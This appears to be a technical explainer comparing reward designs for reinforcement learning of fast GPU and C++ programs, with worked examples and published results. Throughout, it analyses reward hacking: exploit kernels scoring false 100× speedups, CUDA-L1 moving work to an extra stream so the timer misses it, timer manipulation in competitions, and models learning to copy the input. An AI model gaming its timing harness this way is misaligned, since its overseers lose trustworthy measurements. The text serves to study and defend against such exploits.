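In Dai and colleagues' CUDA Agent, the harness compares each kernel with two versions of the reference program. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs each operation as the program reaches it. The other version uses torch.compile, which analyzes the program first and generates faster code, for example by fusing neighboring operations. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel is incorrect}\\ 1 & \text{if it is correct}\\ 2 & \text{if it is also over 5\% faster than eager mode}\\ 3 & \text{if it is over 5\% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile.}\end{cases}$$

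"Over 5% faster" means that the kernel cuts the running time by more than 5%, a speedup above about 1.053×. On some programs torch.compile is no faster than eager mode, so a kernel that beats eager mode by over 5% directly receives a reward of 3.

Dai and colleagues argue that clear targets give the model a better signal than noisy, outlier-prone ratios of running times, and in their own comparison the milestones produced faster kernels. The 5% margin keeps small timing errors from earning credit, but careful timing is still necessary because the margin would not stop an error as large as the 1.91× that Shypula and colleagues measured between identical programs. CUDA Agent's harness reserves GPUs for timing and averages repeated runs, and its training tasks all take between 1 and 100 milliseconds in eager mode.

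The team also removed tasks whose output was constant or nearly the same for different inputs. That filter would have excluded the task on which CUDA-L1 achieved its record 120× speedup, because the task's output is always zero.

In the eight-kernel example, suppose torch.compile runs at 1.3× the speed of eager mode. A kernel then needs a speedup above about 1.37× to get the top reward. The kernels at 0.8×, 0.9× and 1.0× get a reward of 1, those at 1.1× and 1.2× get 2, and those at 1.4×, 1.6× and 100× get 3. After GRPO normalization, the last three have an advantage of +1.15, so the update reinforces the 100× exploit no more strongly than the 1.4× kernel. The gap between the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels is 2.31, about 70% of the gap in the clean group.

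CUDA Agent uses PPO. If its critic predicted 2, the mean of these eight rewards, the top three kernels would get an advantage of +1 and the bottom three −1. The critic would also learn from steadier targets. If its predictions stayed between −1 and 3, its error could not exceed 4, compared with almost 99 for the exploit under the raw ratio.

### Ranking the sampled programs against each other

Ranking the programs in each group removes the need for baselines. In the example, the slowest kernel gets a reward of 1 and the exploit gets 8. The mean reward is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +1.53 and the 1.6× kernel +1.09. The advantage falls by 0.44 with each lower rank, reaching −1.53 for the 0.8× kernel. These advantages would be the same whether the exploit's measured speedup was 1.7× or 1,000×.

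In a group of $G$ programs without ties, the top advantage is

$$A_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}},$$

which approaches 1.73 as the group grows. For 16 programs, the top rank is worth 1.63, less than half of what a lone outlier can reach under the raw ratio.

Ranking within the group also removes some measurement error. If the harness measures all eight programs at about the same time, a general slowdown of the machines affects them all without changing their order.

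Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, rank GPU kernels within the group, but by the number of attempts the model needed and not by speed. (LEAP is a training method from the chipmaker Moore Threads.) The model can try again after seeing its errors, up to a fixed number of turns. A kernel that passes its tests on the first turn ranks above one that passes on the second, and kernels that never pass rank last. The method compares each kernel with every other one in the group and computes

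$$R_i = \frac{N_{\text{worse}} - N_{\text{better}}}{G-1},$$

where $N_{\text{worse}}$ and $N_{\text{better}}$ count the kernels ranked below and above it. Ties count for neither side. GRPO then normalizes these rewards as usual.

The reward for the same result therefore depends on how hard the task is. Suppose two of eight kernels pass on the second turn. If one other kernel passed on the first turn and five failed, each of the two gets (5 − 1)/7 = +0.57. If five passed on the first turn and one failed, each gets −0.57. The formula would work equally well with speedups in place of turns. If there were no ties, it would give the same advantages as the ranks from 1 to 8.

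LEAP's results offer only weak support for ranking. With the rank reward, the trained model produced correct solutions to 202 of KernelBench's 250 tasks within three turns, compared with 198 under standard GRPO rewards. Both versions got 175 right on the first turn. The comparison doesn't measure how fast the solutions run.

### Ranking against human programs

Chambon and colleagues at Meta rank each program against human solutions to the same problem. Programming contests supply plenty of these, but the original tests run too quickly to separate fast solutions from slow ones, so the team built a new dataset, DMC-Optim, from DeepMind's Code Contests collection.

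For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and the team drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept the tests on which the trusted human solutions gave the same output. This added about 430,000 correctness tests and 353,000 speed tests with larger inputs. Of the 12,275 original problems, 2,723 remained after cleaning. In 1,302 of those, the running times of human solutions varied enough for a speed reward, and the team used 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

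The reward calculation goes as follows:

1. The harness runs the program on the correctness tests. A program that fails any of them gets −1.
2. It runs the program on the speed tests with a limit of 10 seconds each. A wrong output also means −1, but a test that reaches the limit simply counts as 10 seconds.
3. For each speed test, it inserts the program's time into the list of human times and computes a percentile, $(\text{rank}-1)/(n-1)$, where $n$ includes the new program. The fastest gets 0 and the slowest gets 1.
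4. It averages these percentiles over all the speed tests.
5. In one version, it also computes this average for every human solution and sorts them all. The program's position in that order is its leaderboard percentile.
6. It compares the average or the leaderboard percentile with a threshold, such as 0.30. A program at or below the threshold gets +1, and a slower one gets −1.

Suppose a problem has five human solutions and three speed tests. A new program comes second of six on the first test, fourth on the second and first on the third. Its percentiles are 0.20, 0.60 and 0, which average 0.27, so it passes a threshold of 0.30. If one human solution has a lower average, the program ranks second on the leaderboard, where its percentile is 0.20.

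The average percentile and the leaderboard percentile rank programs almost identically (their rank correlation is 0.97), but on the training problems they differ by an average of 12.7 percentage points. An average percentile of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that a program beats 70% of the human solutions. Meta's strongest training run applied the 0.30 threshold to the average percentile.

Taking percentiles before averaging limits the effect of isolated timing errors on the score. Each training problem has about 119 speed tests, so a false reading on one test, however extreme, changes the average percentile by less than one point. If the harness averaged speedups instead, one false reading of 1,000× would raise the mean to 9.4× even if the other 118 tests were at 1×.

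Chambon and colleagues compared 17 ways to turn running times into a score. They chose the average percentile because its standard deviation across repeated runs was only 3 points, while strong and weak solutions were about 47 points apart. Ranking programs by total running time was less stable, and a few long tests can dominate that total.

They also tried several ways of combining speed with correctness. The table shows the reward for each outcome when the speed test is pass or fail.

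| Outcome | Single combined gate | Two gates | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and slow | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and fast | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct and slow | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and fast | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The sum gives a fast, wrong program as much reward as a slow, correct one. Both gated versions avoid that. The single gate, used in step 6, seems harsh because it treats a slow, correct program as a failure, but it gave the best balance of speed and correctness in Meta's runs.

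The team subtracts the group mean from these rewards but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Skipping the division is safe here because no reward can exceed +1.

### Scaling speed by the gap to an expert program

The reward that Jing and colleagues designed, called RLPF (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), also adjusts for the task but keeps a continuous measure of speed. Each task comes with a plain baseline program and a faster one by a human expert. If these take $T_b$ and $T_e$ seconds and the new program takes $T$, the reward depends mainly on the share of the gap that the new program closes:

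$$c = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{T_b - T}{T_b - T_e},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

A correct program gets

$$r = \max\big(0.15,\ c + 0.16\,[T<T_b] + 0.10\,[T\le T_e]\big),$$

where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert program takes 2, a 5× speedup. A 2× program takes 5 seconds, closes 63% of the gap between baseline and expert, and earns 0.79. A 4× program earns 1.10, and a 5× or 60× program earns the maximum of 1.26. The first doubling of speed earns most of the reward because it saves most of the time. RLPF's reward therefore reflects what a user with a fixed workload gains more closely than a logarithmic reward does.

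The bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline raises the reward by only about 0.01 at the crossing point, because a correct program that is slightly slower than the baseline already gets the minimum of 0.15. Without the bonus, though, every program that closed less than 15% of the gap would get the same 0.15, and the model would learn nothing from small improvements.

Failed programs get −0.05 if the harness can't find any code, 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. Jing and colleagues added these steps because their starting model solved only 11% of the test tasks, and a group of programs with identical failure scores gives GRPO no learning signal. GRPO's division then scales these small steps up to full-size advantages, as it does with timing noise.

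The next table applies these rewards to the eight-kernel group, all with GRPO normalization. It assumes torch.compile at 1.3×, an expert program at 2× and a human-pool threshold equivalent to 1.5×. In the clean group, the raw ratio gave a gap of 3.27.

| Reward | Exploit | 1.6× kernel | 1.4× kernel | 0.8× kernel | Gap, 1.6× to 0.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.024 |
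| CUDA Agent's thresholds | +1.15 | +1.15 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 2.31 |
| Rank within the group | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | −1.53 | 2.62 |
| Single gate at 1.5× | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| RLPF | +1.91 | +1.00 | +0.54 | −0.97 | 1.97 |

All four alternatives restore most of the contrast, although the exploit still has the highest advantage or shares it.

### The cost of ignoring size

When torch.compile's speedup is 1.3×, CUDA Agent gives the same reward for a 1.5× kernel as for a 60× one. Improvements that don't cross a threshold also don't raise the reward. A model that goes from 1.06× to 1.36× still gets a reward of 2, and one that goes from 0.1× to 1.0× still gets 1, although its kernels are ten times faster.

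A model can learn to go well past a threshold even if doing so earns no extra reward. Thresholds vary in difficulty from task to task, so a technique that adds no reward on an easy task may be necessary on a hard one. A kernel far above the threshold is also less likely to miss it because of a timing error. CUDA Agent's finished kernels reached a geometric mean speedup of 2.11× over torch.compile, although the reward stops rising at 1.053×. The 2.11× figure counts the fastest kernel from each session, so it overstates the speedup of a typical attempt.

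Unlike a cap, ranking within the group never stops rewarding speed. In the earlier example, half of a group reaches 64× and the other half 2×. A cap at 2× gives both halves the same reward, while ranking gives the faster kernels +1 and the slower ones −1. But ranking ignores how much faster one kernel is than another. The top kernel gets 1.53 whether it beats the next one by 1% or by a factor of 40.

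These rewards also make the model more cautious. In the earlier example, the model chooses between a safe kernel that always reaches 1.5× and a risky design that reaches 20× on some attempts and 1× on the rest. The table shows how often the risky design must succeed to earn a higher average reward than the safe kernel, with the expert program's speedup set at 5× for RLPF.

| Reward | Success rate needed |
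|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 2.6% |
| Logarithm | 14% |
| RLPF | 38% |
| Rank within the group | 50% |
| CUDA Agent's thresholds | Never earns more |

For a user who has a fixed workload and runs the first kernel the model writes, the risky design saves more time once it succeeds on 35% of attempts. RLPF starts to favor the risky design at close to that success rate. Rank and threshold rewards favor it only at rates that are too high for this user, and even less suitable for one who can sample many kernels and keep the best.

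Ranking also makes small timing errors matter more. Two kernels at 1.20× and 1.21× are one rank apart, so in a group of eight their advantages differ by 0.44. With raw speedups, GRPO would separate them by only 0.04 in the clean group. If timing measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3%, the slower kernel will appear faster, and get the higher advantage, about 42% of the time.

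With thresholds, timing errors affect the reward only for programs near the boundary. With the same torch.compile speed, it would take a timing error of 14% to move a 1.20× kernel into CUDA Agent's top level, but less than 1% to move a 1.36× kernel there. A program whose true average percentile is 0.28 would miss Meta's 0.30 threshold on about a quarter of runs, given the 3-point standard deviation between runs.

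Chambon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems where human running times hardly varied, and compared it with one trained on their usual problems. With the rank-based reward, 9.1% of its programs were correct and in the top 30% of the human leaderboard, compared with 16.1% for the model trained on the usual problems. With a pass/fail reward for correctness on the same tests, the difference was smaller, at 8.3% compared with 9.3%. When running times hardly varied, the rank-based reward therefore did barely better than the pass/fail reward.

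RLPF has the same weakness when the expert program is only slightly faster than the baseline. If the expert program takes 9.8 seconds and the baseline takes 10, a copy of the baseline that happens to be timed at 9.8 seconds gets a reward of 1.26 instead of 0.15. Jing and colleagues time each program only once during training, and they acknowledge that their method needs a meaningful gap between the two reference programs.

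Strict gates can also leave many groups without a signal. In Meta's runs, 40–50% of groups could have identical rewards at the start of training, usually because every program failed. The effect was smaller on average over the whole run. With an ordinary correctness reward, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped 25% of batches for lack of signal, and adding the speed tests and the 0.30 threshold raised that by 7 percentage points. The rate fell for one of the two 32-billion-parameter models, because the speed requirement restored a signal on problems the model already solved every time.

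Finally, someone has to provide and maintain the references. CUDA Agent's baselines come with PyTorch, so nobody has to write them, but compiled code can be easy to beat. If torch.compile doesn't apply the shortcut in the diagonal-matrix task, a mediocre 2× kernel earns the top reward. RLPF needed expert programs for 1,413 training tasks, although substituting verified programs from GPT-5.4 worked nearly as well.

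Ranking programs against a pool of human solutions also has drawbacks. The median training problem in DMC-Optim had 66 ranked solutions, so passing one moves a program by about 1.5 percentage points on the leaderboard. Where the human solutions are weak, an ordinary program ranks near the top, and once a program beats every human solution on every test, its reward can't rise any further. Chambon and colleagues suggest adding the model's own earlier programs to the pool, but they kept the pool fixed in their experiments.

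Stored human times also go out of date when the machines change. When Chambon and colleagues reran the human solutions for 33 problems, rankings based on the stored times had a correlation of only 0.54 with rankings based on fresh ones. They fitted a correction to about 27 million pairs of old and new timings,

$$t_{\text{now}} = 0.63\,t_{\text{stored}} + 0.053\ \text{seconds},$$

which raised the correlation to 0.96. The constant term matters most for the fastest programs, because 0.053 seconds is a large part of their running time. A later rerun on the same problems gave nearly the same multiplier but a constant of 0.038 seconds, so the team recommends repeating the calibration for each speed evaluation.

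## The case for seeking extreme speedups

Caps, logarithms and ranks all reduce the credit for a program that is far faster than the rest. That makes little sense if the team only wants the fastest program. A company can write a kernel once and run it billions of times, so it can be worth generating thousands of candidates and keeping only the fastest.

The earlier example compared a safe kernel at 1.5× with a risky design that reaches 20× one time in ten and otherwise 1×. With 16 attempts, the risky design has an 81% chance of reaching 20× at least once, and the best of the 16 averages 16.5×, compared with 1.5× for the safe kernel.

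Ordinary training may stop the model from taking such risks. *Kevin* reports that under single-attempt training, the correct kernels did not become very fast because the model optimized for correctness and avoided risky approaches. Sampling more sequences in parallel also stopped improving that model's best result. The version trained on several attempts per sequence kept improving. It also used GRPO, so changing the objective is not the only remedy.

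### TailRL's objective

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method, TailRL, that trains directly for rare high rewards. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a program's reward exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The mean reward, which ordinary training maximizes, is the area under this curve. TailRL maximizes the area under its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

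The logarithm here applies to probabilities, not speedups, and has the opposite effect from a log-speedup reward. Raising the chance of a very fast program from 1% to 2% adds as much to $\log p$ as raising the chance of a mediocre one from 50% to 100%. The gradient weights each threshold $\tau$ by $1/p(\tau)$, so the thresholds that the model rarely reaches count most.

The objective also has an exact link to sampling many programs and keeping the best. If Best-of-$k$ is the expected highest reward among $k$ programs, then

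$$\nabla J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{Best-of-}k.$$

The first term is the ordinary mean reward, and the later terms reward the model for doing well when the user can draw more samples. This objective doesn't require choosing $k$ in advance.

A group of $G$ programs cannot estimate $1/p$ for levels that none of them reach. The practical version of TailRL keeps only the first $G-1$ terms of the sum, which limits the weight on any level to $G-1$. For a group of 16, a level that the model reaches once in a million attempts therefore has a weight of 15 instead of a million.

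### From a group's rewards to advantages

At each reward level, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the programs that exceed it. A program's total credit is what it collects over all the levels below its own reward. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest and $r_{(0)} = \omega_{(0)} = 0$, the credits are

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{G-i+1}, \qquad A_i = \omega_i - \bar\omega.$$

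Suppose 12 of 16 programs are wrong, three copy the input and score 1×, and one reaches 3×. Four programs share the credit for the first unit of reward, so each gets 0.25. The 3× program gets all the credit for the next two units, which brings it to 2.25. Subtracting the mean gives each copy an advantage of +0.06 and the 3× program +2.06, which is 33 times as much. Under RLOO or GRPO, the 3× program's advantage would be only 4.2 times that of a copy.

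In the clean version of the eight-kernel group, TailRL gives the 1.6× kernel an advantage of +0.28 and the 1.4× kernel +0.08. All the other kernels get negative advantages, including the two at 1.2×, which would get slightly positive ones under RLOO.

When the group includes the 100× exploit, the exploit's advantage is +86.2 and the honest kernels' advantages are between −12.4 and −12.2. The gap between the advantages of the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels falls from 0.38 to 0.24. The sum of the group's absolute advantages is now 245 times that of a clean group, compared with 108 times under RLOO.

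TailRL also reinforces an exploit most strongly when it is new. If $k$ programs in a group of eight share one very large reward $M$, their combined advantage is about $M(1-k/8)$, which falls from $0.88M$ for one program to $0.5M$ for four, whereas under RLOO it grows over the same range. This makes TailRL as good at picking up rare exploits as it is at picking up rare breakthroughs.

A team could still take the logarithm of the speedup before applying TailRL, because the paper proves that applying TailRL to a transformed reward is equivalent to giving some thresholds more weight than others. With log-speedups, the exploit's group would have the weight of 14 clean groups instead of 245.

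### TailRL's experiments

The code experiment used slow C++ programs from Shypula and colleagues' PIE dataset. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B for 300 steps, with 64 programs per step and 16 rewrites of each, and ran each method three times. The reward was the raw speedup. To avoid timing noise, the harness ran programs on gem5, a simulated processor that always reports the same time for the same program.

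Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the input was therefore a safe way to get a reward of 1, and models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to do it. More than 98% of their programs passed every test, and their mean reward settled just below 1.

The TailRL model made more mistakes but reached a mean reward of 2.92, and it was still improving when training stopped. On 878 test problems, the best of its 1,024 programs for each problem averaged a 7.7× speedup, compared with 0.98× for GRPO and 0.96× for RLOO.

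The mean rewards are more informative than the best-of-1,024 figures. RLOO is designed to maximize the mean reward, yet TailRL's mean was nearly three times as high, because the model trained with RLOO had settled on copying before it learned to write faster programs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that emphasizing rare successes helps a model move beyond a safe strategy like copying, which benefits even a user who will run only one program.

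The speedup sizes need careful interpretation because they can depend on the test inputs. On a problem that asks for the edit distance between two strings, TailRL's best program out of 64 scored 27×, while the untrained model's best scored 5.05×. The 27× program fills the same table with the same algorithm as the original. It saves time by not clearing the million-entry table first and by using C's lighter input and output functions. These changes can produce a 27× speedup only when the strings are short, so the speedup would shrink on long ones.

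TailRL also did well in three experiments without code:

- **Text mazes.** A small model started with success rates between about 0.01% and 1%. TailRL learned from weak starting points where GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably, but the methods performed similarly from stronger ones. With only four attempts per maze, TailRL failed too.
- **Clicking on screenshots.** The methods differed little on a single attempt. With more attempts, a 3-billion-parameter TailRL model needed 8 to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024, and a 7-billion-parameter one needed 4. The team ran each method only once.
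- **Drawing boxes around objects in photographs.** With 16 samples per image, TailRL beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

The photograph experiment also tested a threshold reward. A model rewarded only for getting more than 50% overlap with the correct box reached 90% overlap on 2% of images. That share rose to 24% with a 75% threshold and to 39% with the continuous reward. This supports the objection that thresholds discourage further improvement, although CUDA Agent's thresholds vary in difficulty from task to task.

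All of these experiments took their reward from a known target or a deterministic simulator, so they provide little evidence about what TailRL would do with a GPU timer whose readings a kernel can manipulate.

### Exponential weights on GPU kernels

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe a method called TTT-Discover that also favors the highest rewards, and they tested it on real GPU kernels. It trains a model on a single problem and keeps the best program found along the way. Its objective is

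$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

and a program with reward $R$ has an advantage of

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} - 1.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the best programs dominate. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the same objective with a factor of $1/\beta$, so it approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ goes to zero and the maximum reward as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

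Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant $\beta$ that worked well across tasks, so the algorithm sets it separately for each group. It raises $\beta$ until the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from uniform reaches $\ln 2$, the value that would result from spreading all the weight evenly over half of the group. The algorithm estimates the expectation in each program's advantage from the other programs in its group.

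In the clean eight-kernel group, this gives a $\beta$ of about 5 and an advantage of +7.6 for the 1.6× kernel. With the exploit, $\beta$ falls to about 0.025. The exploit gets an advantage of +10.8, and would get about the same if its measured speedup were 1,000×. The legitimate kernels all get about −0.6, and the gap in advantage between the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels falls from 8.55 to 0.008.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that adapting $\beta$ keeps a handful of outliers from dominating the update. It does limit an outlier's advantage, as GRPO's division does, but less tightly. In their groups of 64, a single extreme reward can receive an advantage of about 28, compared with 7.9 under GRPO. Adapting $\beta$ also does nothing to preserve the contrast among the other kernels.

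Their main kernel test was TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold, for which the GPU programming community GPUMode had run a competition. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, for about $500. The reward was inversely proportional to the running time, and therefore proportional to the speedup. Most attempts started from a program in an archive, and the algorithm gave priority to programs that had led to fast ones.

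On an H100, the best kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this 15% saving would repay the $500 after about 1,600 hours of running the kernel. However, the method did not beat the best human entry on DeepSeek's attention operation.

The researchers also varied the training objective and the archive separately:

| Training objective | Starting point for attempts | Best H100 time (µs) |
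|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive $\beta$ | Archive | 1,203 |
| Exponential, constant $\beta$ | Archive | 1,484 |
| Mean reward | Archive | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive $\beta$ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Mean reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Exponential weighting cut the best time by 39% compared with training on mean reward when the archive was used, but the choice of objective made almost no difference without it. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. Still, a difference this large on real hardware is the best evidence that seeking extreme speedups can help with kernels. Another search system, *K-Search* (2026), later reached 1,030 microseconds on the same task.

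### Kevin's comparison of sums and maxima

The choice between average and best results also arises within a sequence of attempts. *Kevin* gives each attempt credit for the later ones it leads to, and the team compared two ways of computing that credit:

$$R_t = \sum_{i\ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t = \max_{i\ge t}\, \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i.$$

The sum rewards a sequence with several good kernels, and the maximum rewards one with a single excellent kernel. The team tried both with the discount $\gamma$ set to 0.4 and 0.8. The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ gave weaker results on the first attempt but improved the most over eight attempts. The maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better when the model had fewer attempts.

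This is mild evidence against training only for the best result, since the sum did better even when the team scored each sequence by its fastest kernel. But it doesn't contradict TailRL's results, because TailRL compares independent programs, while Kevin's formula divides credit among successive revisions.

If the fourth attempt records a false 100× speedup, the discount $\gamma$ matters more than the choice of sum or maximum. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.8 passes about eight times as much of the false reward back to the first attempt with either formula.

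### When the highest scores are false

The argument so far assumes that the highest-scoring program is the fastest. If some programs score highly by exploiting flaws in the measurement, taking more samples makes a team more likely to select one. For example, if one program in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, the best of 16 samples is an exploit 1.6% of the time, and the best of 1,024 is an exploit 64% of the time.

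The same rate of exploits would be enough to dominate training. With groups of eight, about 0.8% of groups would contain an exploit. If each exploit registered a 100× speedup and the other groups resembled the clean one, the groups with exploits would have about twice the total weight of all the others under TailRL.

A check that scores exploits as zero helps only if it rarely misses one. The table shows the exploit's advantage in the eight-kernel group when the check misses it and when it catches it. The last column gives the share of exploits the check must catch before training discourages them on average.

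| Method | Missed | Caught | Share it must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −2.22 | 54% |
| TTT-Discover's exponential weights | +10.8 | −1.0 | 92% |
| RLOO | +98.9 | −1.14 | 98.9% |
| TailRL | +86.2 | −0.20 | 99.8% |

Seeking extreme speedups requires nearly perfect verification. TailRL's simulator may come close to that for ordinary C++ programs, but GPU harnesses do not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose GPUMode's competitions partly for their robust evaluation, but *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) reports that exploits in such competitions, including timer manipulation and physically impossible scores, got past the verifier.

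Impossible scores are easy to recognize. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, so an H100 at its peak rate of roughly 990 trillion a second needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Any faster time for a dense multiplication at the precision that rate applies to is suspect. But the limit has to reflect the least work the task requires, so a limit based on dense multiplication could wrongly rule out the program with a genuine 64× speedup on diagonal matrices.

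### Finding one program and training a general model

The harm from a program that wrongly appears fastest depends on what the team keeps from training. TTT-Discover is meant to produce a program, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model can have a very low average reward as long as it finds a record-breaking solution once. For the H100 task, they selected the 20 fastest kernels from 25,600 attempts, timed each three more times and submitted the one with the best average time.

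Timing the chosen kernel again corrects for a lucky first measurement. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which also trains a model during the search, the chosen TriMul kernel took 1,111 microseconds during the search and 1,129 when the researchers timed it again, so luck had lowered the measured time by less than 2%.

People can also read a single program. GPUMode's organizers reviewed TTT-Discover's TriMul kernels and found that their strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. They also noticed that the kernels store intermediate values in half precision, which a speedup figure alone would not have revealed. The competition's tolerances allow this, but the organizers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

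An exploit can still ruin a search. TTT-Discover ranks each archived program by the best result it has led to, so lower scores don't offset a false record, and later attempts may keep building on it. But the team can reject the winning program, fix the harness and start again, losing one run.

When a team trains a general model, the product is the model. TailRL's code experiment generated about 307,000 programs per run, too many to read, and each one affected the model's weights before anyone picked the best one. Deleting a false record speedup afterwards would not undo those updates.

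Exploits may also carry over to new tasks more easily than real insights. Replacing a diagonal-matrix multiplication with a row-by-row product helps only on tasks with that structure, but moving work to an extra stream, as CUDA-L1 learned to do, keeps the same timer from counting that work on almost any task. A model trained on many tasks would therefore earn reward for the exploit far more often than for the insight. Neither the TailRL nor the TTT-Discover paper measures how far an exploit learned on one task spreads to others.

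## Do transformed rewards produce faster code? The controlled comparisons

Ranking, capping or thresholding rewards is worth the drawbacks only if the trained model writes faster programs. The direct test is to train the same model twice on the same tasks and change only the reward, but few teams have done this. The TailRL and TTT-Discover experiments don't answer the question, because they changed how the algorithm weighs the rewards and kept the measured reward the same.

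### CUDA Agent with and without thresholds

Dai and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained CUDA Agent with its usual rewards of −1, 1, 2 and 3, and then with the raw speedup over torch.compile,

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{compile}}}{t_{\text{new}}},$$

with −1 for an incorrect kernel in both versions. The starting model was ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The full system trained for 150 steps. The table gives results on KernelBench's 250 tasks.

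| Measure | Before training | Raw ratio | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager mode | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 27.2% | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over eager mode | 0.95× | 1.70× | 2.60× |
| Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile | 0.69× | 1.25× | 2.11× |

The system trained with the raw speedup ratio as its reward still did much better than the starting model, but worse than Claude Opus 4.5, which beat torch.compile on 66.4% of the tasks in the same agent setup without any training for it.

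A model trained on thresholds should do well on the share of kernels faster than torch.compile, since the top reward level requires beating torch.compile by 5%. The threshold model also won on the geometric mean, which is a harder test for it because a 1.06× kernel and a 5× kernel earn the same reward.

The geometric mean isn't neutral either. Training on the raw ratio optimizes the arithmetic mean, which the paper doesn't report and which a few huge speedups can raise well above the geometric mean. For example, five kernels at 100× and 237 at about 1.14× would have a geometric mean of 1.25× and an arithmetic mean of 3.2×. The raw-ratio model could therefore have had the higher arithmetic mean, though its gains would then have come from a handful of easy tasks.

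The main text reports one result for each reward and no repeated runs. The 36-percentage-point difference amounts to 91 tasks, far too many for the choice of tasks to explain. But a single training run can go badly for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, training collapsed when the team left out either of two warm-up stages, and the last checkpoint before the collapse beat torch.compile on only about 50% of tasks. The paper doesn't list the raw-ratio run among those that collapsed.

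Replacing the thresholds also changed the weight given to speed, in addition to the treatment of outliers. Suppose a kernel already beats eager mode and improves from 0.95× to 1.10× relative to torch.compile. Its raw reward rises by 0.15, while its threshold reward rises from 2 to 3, almost seven times as much. Yet getting a kernel correct in the first place is worth a similar amount under both rewards (1.95 and 3). Giving speed more weight in the raw reward might therefore remove some of its disadvantage.

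The agent's written instructions also favour the thresholds, because the instructions are to keep optimizing until the kernel beats torch.compile by at least 5%, which is where the top reward begins.

The experiment is good evidence that these thresholds worked better than this raw ratio, but much weaker evidence that outliers were the reason, because Dai and colleagues don't report how many extreme speedups the raw-ratio run produced. There may have been few, since their harness already blocked several known exploits.

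### Meta's running-time rewards

Chambon and colleagues tested more kinds of reward, on programming-contest problems. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 10,000 steps, about 30 passes over their 1,000 training problems, and then sampled 20 programs for each of 302 test problems. Their strict speed measure is the share of programs that are correct and rank in the fastest 30% of the human leaderboard. They also report the shares in the fastest 50% and 10%.

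The simplest speed reward tested gives a correct program more credit the shorter its average running time, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The table compares it with correctness-only training and with a gate that rewards only correct programs whose average percentile is in the top 30%.

| Reward and tests | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
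| Correctness only, added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Running time, linear, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Running time, logarithmic, original tests | 43.2% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Running time, linear, speed tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Running time, logarithmic, speed tests | 42.5% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Top-30% gate | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

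On the top-30% measure, the running-time rewards score 42–57% lower than the gate. The 57% figure comes from the original tests, which are too short to time well, so about 42% is the fairer figure. Correctness-only training with the added tests reaches 9.3%. Rewarding running time adds less than 2 percentage points to that, and the gate adds almost 10.

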